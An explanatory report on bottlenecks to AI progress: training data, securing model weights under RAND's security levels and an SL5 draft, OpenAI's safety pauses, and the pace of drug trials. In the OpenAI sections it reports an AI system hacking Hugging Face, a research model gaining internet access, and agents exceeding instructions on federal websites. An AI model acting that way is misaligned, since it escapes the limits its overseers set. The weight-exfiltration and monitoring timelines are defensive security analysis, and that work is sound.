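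Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. The experiment that combined model recipes and text collections from different years offers a rough check on this estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the progress came from data.

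If data then improved at half its old speed and recipes at their full speed, the same progress would take about 1.5 times as long. It would take more than twice as long only if data improved at less than a quarter of its old speed. If data stopped improving, the same progress would take almost three times as long. Forethought's judgement is therefore reasonable if improving data gets two or three times harder, but not if it gets ten times harder. The two-thirds figure could be quite different for a frontier developer, whose models are far larger.

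Developers have already pushed their coding data close to the best human work, so they should be starting to see the first slowdown there, but nothing published so far shows it. The second slowdown can't appear until AI invents techniques important enough to make existing writing outdated.

### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought also claims that the slowdowns would delay an acceleration without ending it. In its example, AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes each step take 50% longer, they take six months and 1.5 months. The total is 7.5 months instead of five, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

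The result depends on data problems slowing both steps equally. This example leaves a lot of room for error, since the second step would have to take six times as long as it otherwise would before the acceleration disappeared. There is much less room if the steps would otherwise have taken four and three months. If data problems made the first step 50% longer and doubled the second, each would take six months and there would be no acceleration.

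Data problems could get worse if each new technique were more unfamiliar than the last, or if better examples took ever more computing power to produce. They could also get milder, because once AI learns as efficiently as people, it will need only a few write-ups to learn a new technique, and the paradigm tax will end. Forethought's argument shows that someone who already expected progress to accelerate should still expect it to if the handicap stays about the same. It does not show that progress would have accelerated without the handicap, and the simple figures from Cunningham and colleagues indicate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

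A harder problem, raised by a reader of Forethought's newsletter, is that researchers need good judgement about techniques that keep changing. People acquire this judgement from few examples. If AI can't, an intelligence explosion may not start until someone solves sample efficiency. Forethought expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, which would help the explosion start, but human decisions would still slow it down.

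### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that better sample efficiency does not help where the data does not exist. He points out that code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the web has descriptions of the work and advice about it. Learning to negotiate from such material is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Much of what skilled people know is also tacit, meaning that they can use it but have never put it into words.

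Simulations can't replace the missing data, in Reed's view, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of that job is any good. Some of the information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows which of two new products customers will prefer until they can buy them. An AI that improves only against its own tests might therefore score higher on them without getting better at the work.

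Reed applies this to chipmaking, according to Transformer. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, described the job aloud and helped the AI when it got stuck, Reed would still expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Reed thinks many such delays could add several years.

Forethought answers that trained models transfer poorly between tasks but methods of learning transfer well. A network trained only on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero has trained networks to master each game. Similarly, human learning evolved for a very different life, yet people use it for physics and accounting. Developers could test a new method on many unfamiliar digital tasks, and then on a few real ones. Reed doubts that they could choose the best method without testing on a wide range of real problems. This is the main point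 in dispute, and experiments could help settle it. Forethought's case would be much stronger if a method developed on code and mathematics also let models learn unfamiliar games and office software within hours.

Patel has moved closer to Forethought's view. In June, Patel thought models needed enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel still thinks AI is worse than people at most jobs, and notes that a model can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel's view of AI research has changed. In November, Patel argued that the people who improved pre-training data were mostly AI researchers, who used better filters and better synthetic text and did not need expertise in the subjects the data covered.

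Ege Erdil, chief technology officer of Mechanize (Niederman, Yang and Erdil), is much less confident of an early intelligence explosion. He still expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, according to Patel. Beating a game would be a useful test of sample efficiency if the AI had not practised it beforehand.

### Self-driving cars

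Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that real-world learning is slow. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which it could do without hurting anyone. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but the process took decades because safety and practical limits slowed every round.

A car that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less driving to train, but its developer would still have to show that it was safe. Suppose human drivers have a serious crash once in every million hours. To be 95% confident that the car does at least as well, the developer needs about three million hours without a serious crash. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days to drive that long. More cars would shorten the wait but also expose more people to a system that might not be safe.

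The comparison is therefore strongest for work in which mistakes are dangerous or results arrive slowly. It is weaker for bookkeeping or preparing slides, where a person can check a draft and a mistake usually does little harm.

### Recording a thousand people in every job

Forethought proposes a faster way to gather data for wide deployment. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That gives 1,000 × 4/12, or about 333 years of experience. If a person needs five years to master the job, the AI would have about 67 times that much experience to learn from.

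This assumes that AI will by then be at least as sample-efficient as people. If AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person does, a skill that takes a person one year to learn would require 1,000 years of recordings, and the developer would need 3,000 people. If AI needed 100,000 times as much, the developer would need 300,000 people, which is more than many occupations employ.

Three hundred years of recordings also lack some of what people learn in a long career. In four months, a tax accountant sees only part of the yearly cycle, and an engineer on a five-year project doesn't learn whether an early decision was right. The cameras record what people do but often not why, and McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current methods. The AI would probably also have to practice by doing some of the work under supervision, as the teenager learns to drive by driving.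 For skills specific to one position, Forethought expects the AI to learn by shadowing the person in that job, which would take longer.

The cost would be manageable. If each person received an extra $5,000 a month, recording one job would cost $20 million, and recording a thousand would cost $20 billion, about what OpenAI is projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The recordings could all take place at once.

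### Getting employers to agree

Forethought is less sure that employers would consent. A company's records of how it works may give it its competitive advantage, and an AI that learned from them could end up helping its competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

A large enough payment might persuade many companies to sell their data, since AI that learned from all of them could be worth far more than their present profits. But each company may gain by holding out. In Forethought's example, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each if they split it equally. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of it because it controls what the AI still lacks. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Each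 company is therefore tempted to hold out for $4. Forethought does not know how realistic this example is.

A more promising deal would let the AI learn from one company's records and work only for that company. This would protect the company's advantage but lose the benefit of pooling data across companies. An employer with 30 people in a job would collect only ten years of combined experience in four months, so the plan would depend even more on the AI learning well from little data. Employees might refuse to help train their replacements, and privacy law could slow the use of customer records.

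Unlimited AI labour could write the contracts and remove private details from the recordings, but the employer would still have to sign. Forethought expects competition to push employers to agree, because companies that refuse would struggle once a competitor had adopted AI. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of an intelligence explosion. A public hospital or a tax office could refuse for much longer because it has no competitors.

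## Protecting model weights from theft

The results of most of a developer's spending on chips, experiments and data are stored in a file of weights a few terabytes in size. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief needs the model's design as well as its weights, but may be able to work out the design from the weights. The thief also benefits from the earlier research, which usually costs much more than the final training run.

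Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A competitor that steals the leader's newest weights has a model as capable as the leader's until the leader finishes its next one.

Unlike a lack of chips, weak security doesn't stop a developer from training a model. It slows development only if a company or government decides that a model must wait for better protection. The length of the wait then depends on the safeguard that takes longest to put in place.

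### Why weights in use are hard to guard

To serve customers, a company has to load the model's weights onto chips in several data centres and connect those data centres to the internet. Researchers need the weights too, and some customers run the model on their own machines. The company could keep a spare copy on a disk in a vault, but a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy elsewhere.

Large model weights are easier to protect because a company can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the machines holding them. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each token of output takes up 4 bytes. A research team whose model produces 25,000 tokens a second needs an outgoing connection of 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy the weights. That is slightly longer than the average lag of Chinese models behind American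 ones, so a competitor that far behind would gain little from stealing the weights this slowly.

A public service that sends out 10 million tokens a second transmits 40 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out a model's weights, a file of about 2 terabytes, in about 14 hours. A thief who used only 1% of that traffic to avoid detection would need 58 days.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind, since a limit that suits a research team would shut down a public service.

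### RAND's five security levels

Most of the field's terms come from the same RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It groups 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, into nine classes. They include running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Strong protection against one class does not make up for weak protection against another, because attackers can reach the weights through either.

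RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level can probably stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
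| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, monitoring for insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, advanced checks on insiders |
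| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Insiders have much smaller budgets than criminal groups but already have access, so RAND judged that stopping either takes about the same effort. Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because RAND assumes that a state will already know how to get through some of them.

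The experts mostly agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. One dispute was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company had to cut the number to the low tens to be secure, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run tests on a model without copying its weights would reduce the conflict.

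### Where the companies stand

Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 study, concluded in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the companies did not plan to secure their systems robustly, judging by their public commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for models with similar risks. Nevo gives two reasons why companies do not plan stronger security: a company suffers only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not.

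The companies have since done more to protect their weights, but it is hard to place them on RAND's scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring and a programme against insider risks. These resemble measures from several of RAND's levels, and a list is not enough to judge how well they would work against a particular attacker.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI systems hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was responding by separating riskier work from the internet, removing vulnerable shared services and reducing permanent access rights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, places similar measures at the third of five levels. This suggests that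 OpenAI was still completing level 3 that summer, although a company can be ahead on some measures and behind on others.

No company appears to be at SL5. A draft standard for SL5, published in March 2026, describes it as a level for companies to reach in the coming years. The draft's contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

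### Starting years before the need

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on requirements that take years to meet.

In this design, the company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in enclaves on that network, each in a single building. Code runs in an enclave only after the company has tested and cryptographically signed it, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. AI-written experiments can run without a full human review on confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network.

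Construction has to start early because the safeguards are part of the building. The sensitive areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding that stops radio signals from escaping, and double sets of doors that admit one person at a time. Windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is comparable to OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, so money is not the main obstacle.

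SL5 also requires new chips that keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around them, encrypt the data they send to other chips, and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not try to defend against physical attacks. Designers have to include these features before they send a chip to the factory, so a company that asks for them after the chip goes on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

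Staffing is the third slow requirement. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The company must recheck them every 13 months. The company can only use records legally open to private employers, so the draft warns that SL5 may require government help.

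### Two years may be too late

Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, because its models would then be especially valuable to a hostile state. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Dario Amodei, who said AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor.

Some forecasts published later leave even less time before research is automated. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is probably a year or two before SL5 would be ready. Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 falls within the target period, while Thomas Kwa's and Ege Erdil's later dates would leave at least two years to spare.

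If the AI Futures Project is right, a new large site would not be ready in time even if work started immediately. At the usual pace of construction, a gigawatt data centre begun in December 2026 would open in early 2029, even if its security features added no time. Smaller buildings might be ready sooner. Nevo proposes pilot sites that can run models but not pre-train them, and that could house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. These sites would protect the finished weights but not the training run that produced them.

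### Ideas in people's heads

A thief who fails to steal the weights may still learn how the developer made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study how to protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Their July 2026 study, which came out of a workshop they held with twenty experts in May 2025, lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and defines five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker.

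An idea is much harder to contain than a file. It may exist in code, notes, messages and slides, and in the memory of everyone who has worked on it. Some of the most valuable ideas are short. Participants at the workshop thought someone could give away an idea as important as attention, the transformer's core mechanism, in a chat at a party. A transfer limit of 100 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of the 2-terabyte weights by months, but that of a two-page description by less than a tenth of a second.

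Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a thief needs chips and engineers to apply a stolen method. The method can then improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A full year of software progress is about a threefold gain in efficiency. If a follower stole that much while effective compute was growing twelvefold a year for both the follower and the leader, its lag would shrink by about five months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some methods would not suit the follower's chips and it would have discovered others anyway.

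The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that no single person can give away everything. At level 2, teams are only expected to limit sensitive work to people who need it, and level 3 makes the divisions formal. Level 4 adds encryption between compartments, limits on foreign travel and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines. At level 5, staff can't do sensitive work from home, some may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

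The last rule could seriously slow research, because researchers often combine ideas from different areas. It would also restrict the sharing of results, which Trammell considers essential for large groups of AI researchers. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal one team's secrets to another.

Automation might make secrecy easier in other ways. Researchers can spread ideas when they change employers or talk at conferences, and fewer people would need to know each idea if AI systems did most of the research. The company would then depend more on its models not leaking information.

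### What security costs in research speed

A fixed delay for security matters more as other work gets faster. Suppose a change to the training code used to take five days to write and one day to test. The approval that SL5 requires adds a day, so the job takes seven days instead of six. If AI writes the code in an hour, the same approval almost doubles the time, from just over one day to just over two. AI could do some of the checking, but only as far as the company trusted it to find code that a skilled attacker had disguised.

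Limits on outgoing data also restrict how many AI agents can do research at once. If each agent sends 50 tokens a second out of the enclave, a connection of 100 kilobytes a second can serve 500 agents. Serving 10,000 agents takes 2 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the 2-terabyte weights in 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its answers. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the same number of agents could work with a tenth of the bandwidth, and the theft would take almost four months.

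Companies could no longer train one model across several sites in the usual way, because enclaves are not allowed to connect to one another. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites on disks once a day, but calls this speculative. Training at a single large site would avoid the problem, if the site can get enough electricity.

All data from outside must also wait in a separate area until the company has screened it for hidden attacks. If the company screened 30 billion web documents and its software flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 3 million documents to check. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 25 people. The draft lets staff check a sample instead. A larger problem is that nobody knows how to reliably detect hidden attacks by highly skilled attackers.

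### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has already accepted some delays for security, although its immediate worry was what its models might do rather than theft. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data help protect against both.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Some work stopped for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety research.

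OpenAI also set deadlines for responding to warnings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the job. In that hour, an attacker could take about 7% of the weights at 40 megabytes a second, the speed of the public service above.

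In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI was also reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that one agent had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

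The direct cost was moderate. OpenAI is projected to spend about $52 million a day on research computing in 2026. If all of its research chips had stood idle for the 11 days of the second pause, it would have wasted about $570 million. The true cost was probably much lower, because the pause covered only the most capable models and the chips could do other work. Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year.

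A lasting restriction may slow development more than a temporary one. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. A model learning to work on the web will have to practise on saved pages or copies of websites, which cost money to build and go out of date. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much this slows its training, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the rule is a minor expense or a real constraint.

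### What AI speeds up for each side

RAND defines attackers partly by how many people they have and how long they work, and AI labour can add to both. If agents let ten criminals do the work of a hundred specialists, the criminals gain some of the abilities of a state, and measures that were once enough for SL3 may no longer stop them. They would still lack a state's legal cover, access to communication networks and infrastructure built over decades.

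Defenders can use AI to inspect code, rewrite it in safer programming languages and help prove that critical programs do only what they should. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test its defences with simulated attacks, according to Campus Technology. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems. Finding flaws faster also leaves defenders with a growing backlog of repairs while they have to replace some of their encryption.

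Unlimited AI labour would speed up the slowest parts of SL5 much less. Construction and chip production would take about as long as before. AI could search public records in minutes, but background checks for the most sensitive jobs also include interviews with applicants and people who know them. More money would let a company put up several buildings and vet many people at once, but it wouldn't much shorten the time each building or check takes.

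However, AI labour might replace some of the new hardware. Thiergart and colleagues describe how companies could manage without help from chipmakers by running only programs that they have verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This approach makes the software more complicated to write and check, but AI is good at that work. The approach would not protect a chip from someone who could physically open it.

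### Whether SL5 is possible for a model in use

Some experts in RAND's 2024 study claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND wrote that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible". It also thought ordinary commercial products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. A company that sells access to its model needs an internet connection.

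The design by Thiergart and colleagues avoids this problem by not serving the public from the isolated network. They argue that once AI can do research, a frontier model will be worth more for the company's own work than for sale. The company could keep its newest model isolated and sell a weaker one. Companies already keep their strongest models private for some time before release, and isolating them then would not reduce sales. A longer delay would be expensive for a company that pays for its chips with revenue from customers, particularly if a competitor was selling its best model.

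RAND defines SL5 as a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, but not all. The limit on outgoing data is especially valuable against those that get through, because it slows a theft even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed.

The reply is convincing for a model that only the company uses, but much less so for one that serves the public. For the latter, RAND recommends developing sealed hardware that runs the model without ever releasing its weights, similar to the devices banks use to protect encryption keys. Even the isolated design depends on measures nobody has shown to work, including private vetting that can catch a foreign agent and reliable screening of training data.

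A company could not easily find out whether its model weights were safe from states, because states keep their best methods secret and most of their attacks never become public. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies test the most important AI systems every three months by attacking them with the agencies' advanced methods and sometimes an employee's login. Only the government could provide such a test, and a company would need to pass it repeatedly because attackers' methods would keep improving.

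## Running laboratory experiments and clinical trials

People can use a trained model to work on problems outside computing, such as finding new medicines. Amodei has predicted that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. McCarty replies in *Levers for Biological Progress* that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical, not computational. Much of the work takes place in hospitals and in wet laboratories, which handle physical samples such as cells, proteins and chemicals. Delays there don't slow the training of the next model, but they limit how soon patients benefit from it.

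### From a molecule to an approved drug

A new drug takes 12 to 15 years from research to approval, according to OpenAI, and trials in people account for a median of 8.3 of those years. The average length of the trials rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

An ordinary drug project starts when researchers choose a target, usually a protein they think contributes to a disease. They then design a molecule that binds to the protein and changes what it does. Both steps are mostly thinking and computing, so AI can shorten them a great deal. In *From Data to Drugs*, by Alucozai, Fondrie and Sperry, David Reese of the drug company Amgen says AI-based methods have helped halve the time it takes to discover antibodies.

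A laboratory then has to make the molecule. AI can plan the chemical steps in minutes, but the reactions themselves still take time, and a chemist or a robot has to purify the product. If the drug is a protein, the laboratory must copy a piece of DNA and insert it into cells that will produce the protein. McCarty estimates that this takes up to a week, because it involves several steps that each take between a few hours and a day.

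Tests in cells show whether the molecule does what its designers intended. Preparing the dishes is quick, and robots can do much of it. But human cells divide only about once a day, so a culture that has to grow a thousandfold needs about ten days. Tests in animals then show how the body absorbs the drug and whether the drug is harmful. Staff can give a dose in minutes, but they may wait weeks or months for the disease or a side effect to develop.

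Trials in people usually have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs:

| Phase | People | Main purpose | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs that the drug works | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
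| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Proof that it works and is safe | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The thinking in a trial goes into choosing the dose, the patients and the measurements. The hands-on work includes preparing hospitals, recruiting patients, shipping the drug and checking the data. Reese says that enrolling the patients for a mid-stage trial can by itself take up to 18 months. The biological wait, during which doctors must follow each patient, lasts from weeks to years depending on the disease.

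Even if each phase took its longest usual time, the three would total only about six and a half years. The median is 8.3 years, so almost two years probably go to things like planning the next trial, raising money and waiting for regulators.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested how much laboratory work a language model could take over. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells. Each recipe combined cell extract, DNA and chemicals. Robots mixed the ingredients in tiny wells, left them for about 20 hours and measured the protein by its green glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

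The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments, which probably include some outside these six rounds. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

People still did much of the work, including preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. When GPT-5 noted that identical reactions gave very different results, staff changed some of the solutions so the robots could measure them out more precisely. They also bought chemicals GPT-5 had suggested and retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes. The retests mattered because the cheapest recipe made ten times as much protein per litre in a tube as in a tiny well.

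The largest improvement came in the fourth round, but how much GPT-5 contributed to it is unclear. Before that round, staff had switched to better DNA and better cell extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper containing the record recipe.

Biology was not the main cause of delay in this project. If all the plates in each round had run at once, the six 20-hour incubations would have taken five days of the six months. More robots and faster deliveries could have saved much of the remaining time. This fits the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that "the bottleneck is iteration" in much of life science and that automated laboratories can remove it.

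But OpenAI and Ginkgo chose a quick experiment that was scored automatically. If each of the six rounds had needed ten days of cell growth, the growth alone would have taken two months. If each round had required waiting three months for mice to develop a disease, the experiment would have taken a year and a half.

Robots also miss problems that nobody has told them to look for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. Rodriques expects people to stay involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

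### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA to decide on it in early 2027. In June 2026 it outperformed an approved competitor in a Phase 3 trial, according to IntuitionLabs. Whether it counts as AI-designed is disputed, because its developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation and chose a target that others had already validated. They began around 2016, so development will have taken about 11 years even if the FDA approves the drug on time.

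Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is being tested against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs and usually kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs. This result is promising, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Insilico has announced a Phase 3 trial with 320 patients, which PharmaVoice reports will run for 52 weeks in China.

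Other candidates have disappointed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). Recursion found in a mid-stage trial that a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe, but saw little evidence that it worked (Fortune, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025).

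*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) compared the trial success rates of drugs from companies built around AI with the industry average. These drugs succeeded in 80% to 90% of Phase 1 trials, substantially above the average, and in about 40% of Phase 2 trials, close to the average. This suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can safely take, but has not yet improved the odds that those molecules treat the disease.

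The Phase 2 figure is based on very few drugs. In a later analysis that IntuitionLabs cites, only eight AI-discovered drugs, or 6.8% of the total, had completed Phase 2. If three out of eight drugs succeed, the true success rate could be between about 9% and 76%. The trials so far therefore don't show whether AI makes drugs much more effective, slightly more effective or no more effective.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the review, writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that more than a million molecules are known to act on a biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid serious harm and act on something that drives the disease. Daphne Koller, who runs the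 drug company insitro, thinks choosing a target is now harder than designing molecules for it. AI can design the molecules quickly, but researchers often don't know which target to choose.

AI can also help personalise treatment. Moderna and Merck use it to choose targets in each patient's tumour, and give the resulting treatment with an existing cancer medicine. They have announced that a Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning. This is progress, but recent language models can have contributed little to treatments that entered trials before the models existed. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes this point about a cancer vaccine that entered Phase 1 in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

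### Faster discovery and fewer failures

AI could speed up medicine by finding candidates sooner or by finding candidates that fail less often, and these would affect the schedule very differently. Suppose a drug takes 13.5 years, the middle of OpenAI's range, with 8.3 of those years spent in trials. OpenAI also puts the success rate at 7.9%, so companies have to start trials of about 13 drugs for each one approved.

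| What changes | Years before trials | Years in trials | Total years | Drugs entering trials per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 13 |
| Work before trials takes half as long | 2.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 13 |
| Work before trials takes no time | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Twice as many drugs pass Phase 2 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 6 |
| Trials take one year | 5.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 13 |

If AI halves the time spent on work before trials, drug development becomes about 1.2 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.6 times, and the work can't be instant because it includes tests in cells and animals. Cutting the trials to one year would help much more, making the whole process 2.2 times as fast.

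Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 would double the number of approvals from the same number of trials, though each successful drug would still take as long to reach patients. It could also shorten the wait for the first treatment for a disease. Suppose a company can afford only one Phase 2 trial at a time, each takes two years, and a third of candidates pass. It will need three trials on average, or six years, to get one success. If two-thirds pass, it will need one and a half trials, or three years.

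Bender, Shaywitz and their co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates, and found that higher clinical success rates, especially around Phase 2, had the largest effect on productivity. Shaywitz notes that much AI work still focuses on finding molecules, because researchers have far more data for that task.

Faster discovery also helps less when companies cannot test the drug candidates they already have. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu of Formation Bio recalls offering a promising candidate to a large drug company, which answered that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

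### The dispute over one-year trials

In a 2026 interview, Patel said to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would become much faster "but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the published transcript Patel proposes it, and Amodei neither accepts nor rejects it.

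Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, distinguishes the chance that a drug succeeds from the time it takes to test it. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company must still recruit patients, prepare hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the results. AI can help a little by drafting documents, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials, but Teslo thinks it will not shorten trials much without major changes to the rules.

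The investor Bijan Salehizadeh makes a similar prediction in Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026). He fears that AI will mostly speed up statistics and paperwork, but that negotiating with hundreds or thousands of hospitals and enrolling their patients will stay slow.

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's best evidence. Researchers can predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. These drugs pass Phase 3 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57.8% for drugs in general. That average is about twice the FDA's figure, probably because the two use different definitions, but the osteoporosis rate is clearly above both.

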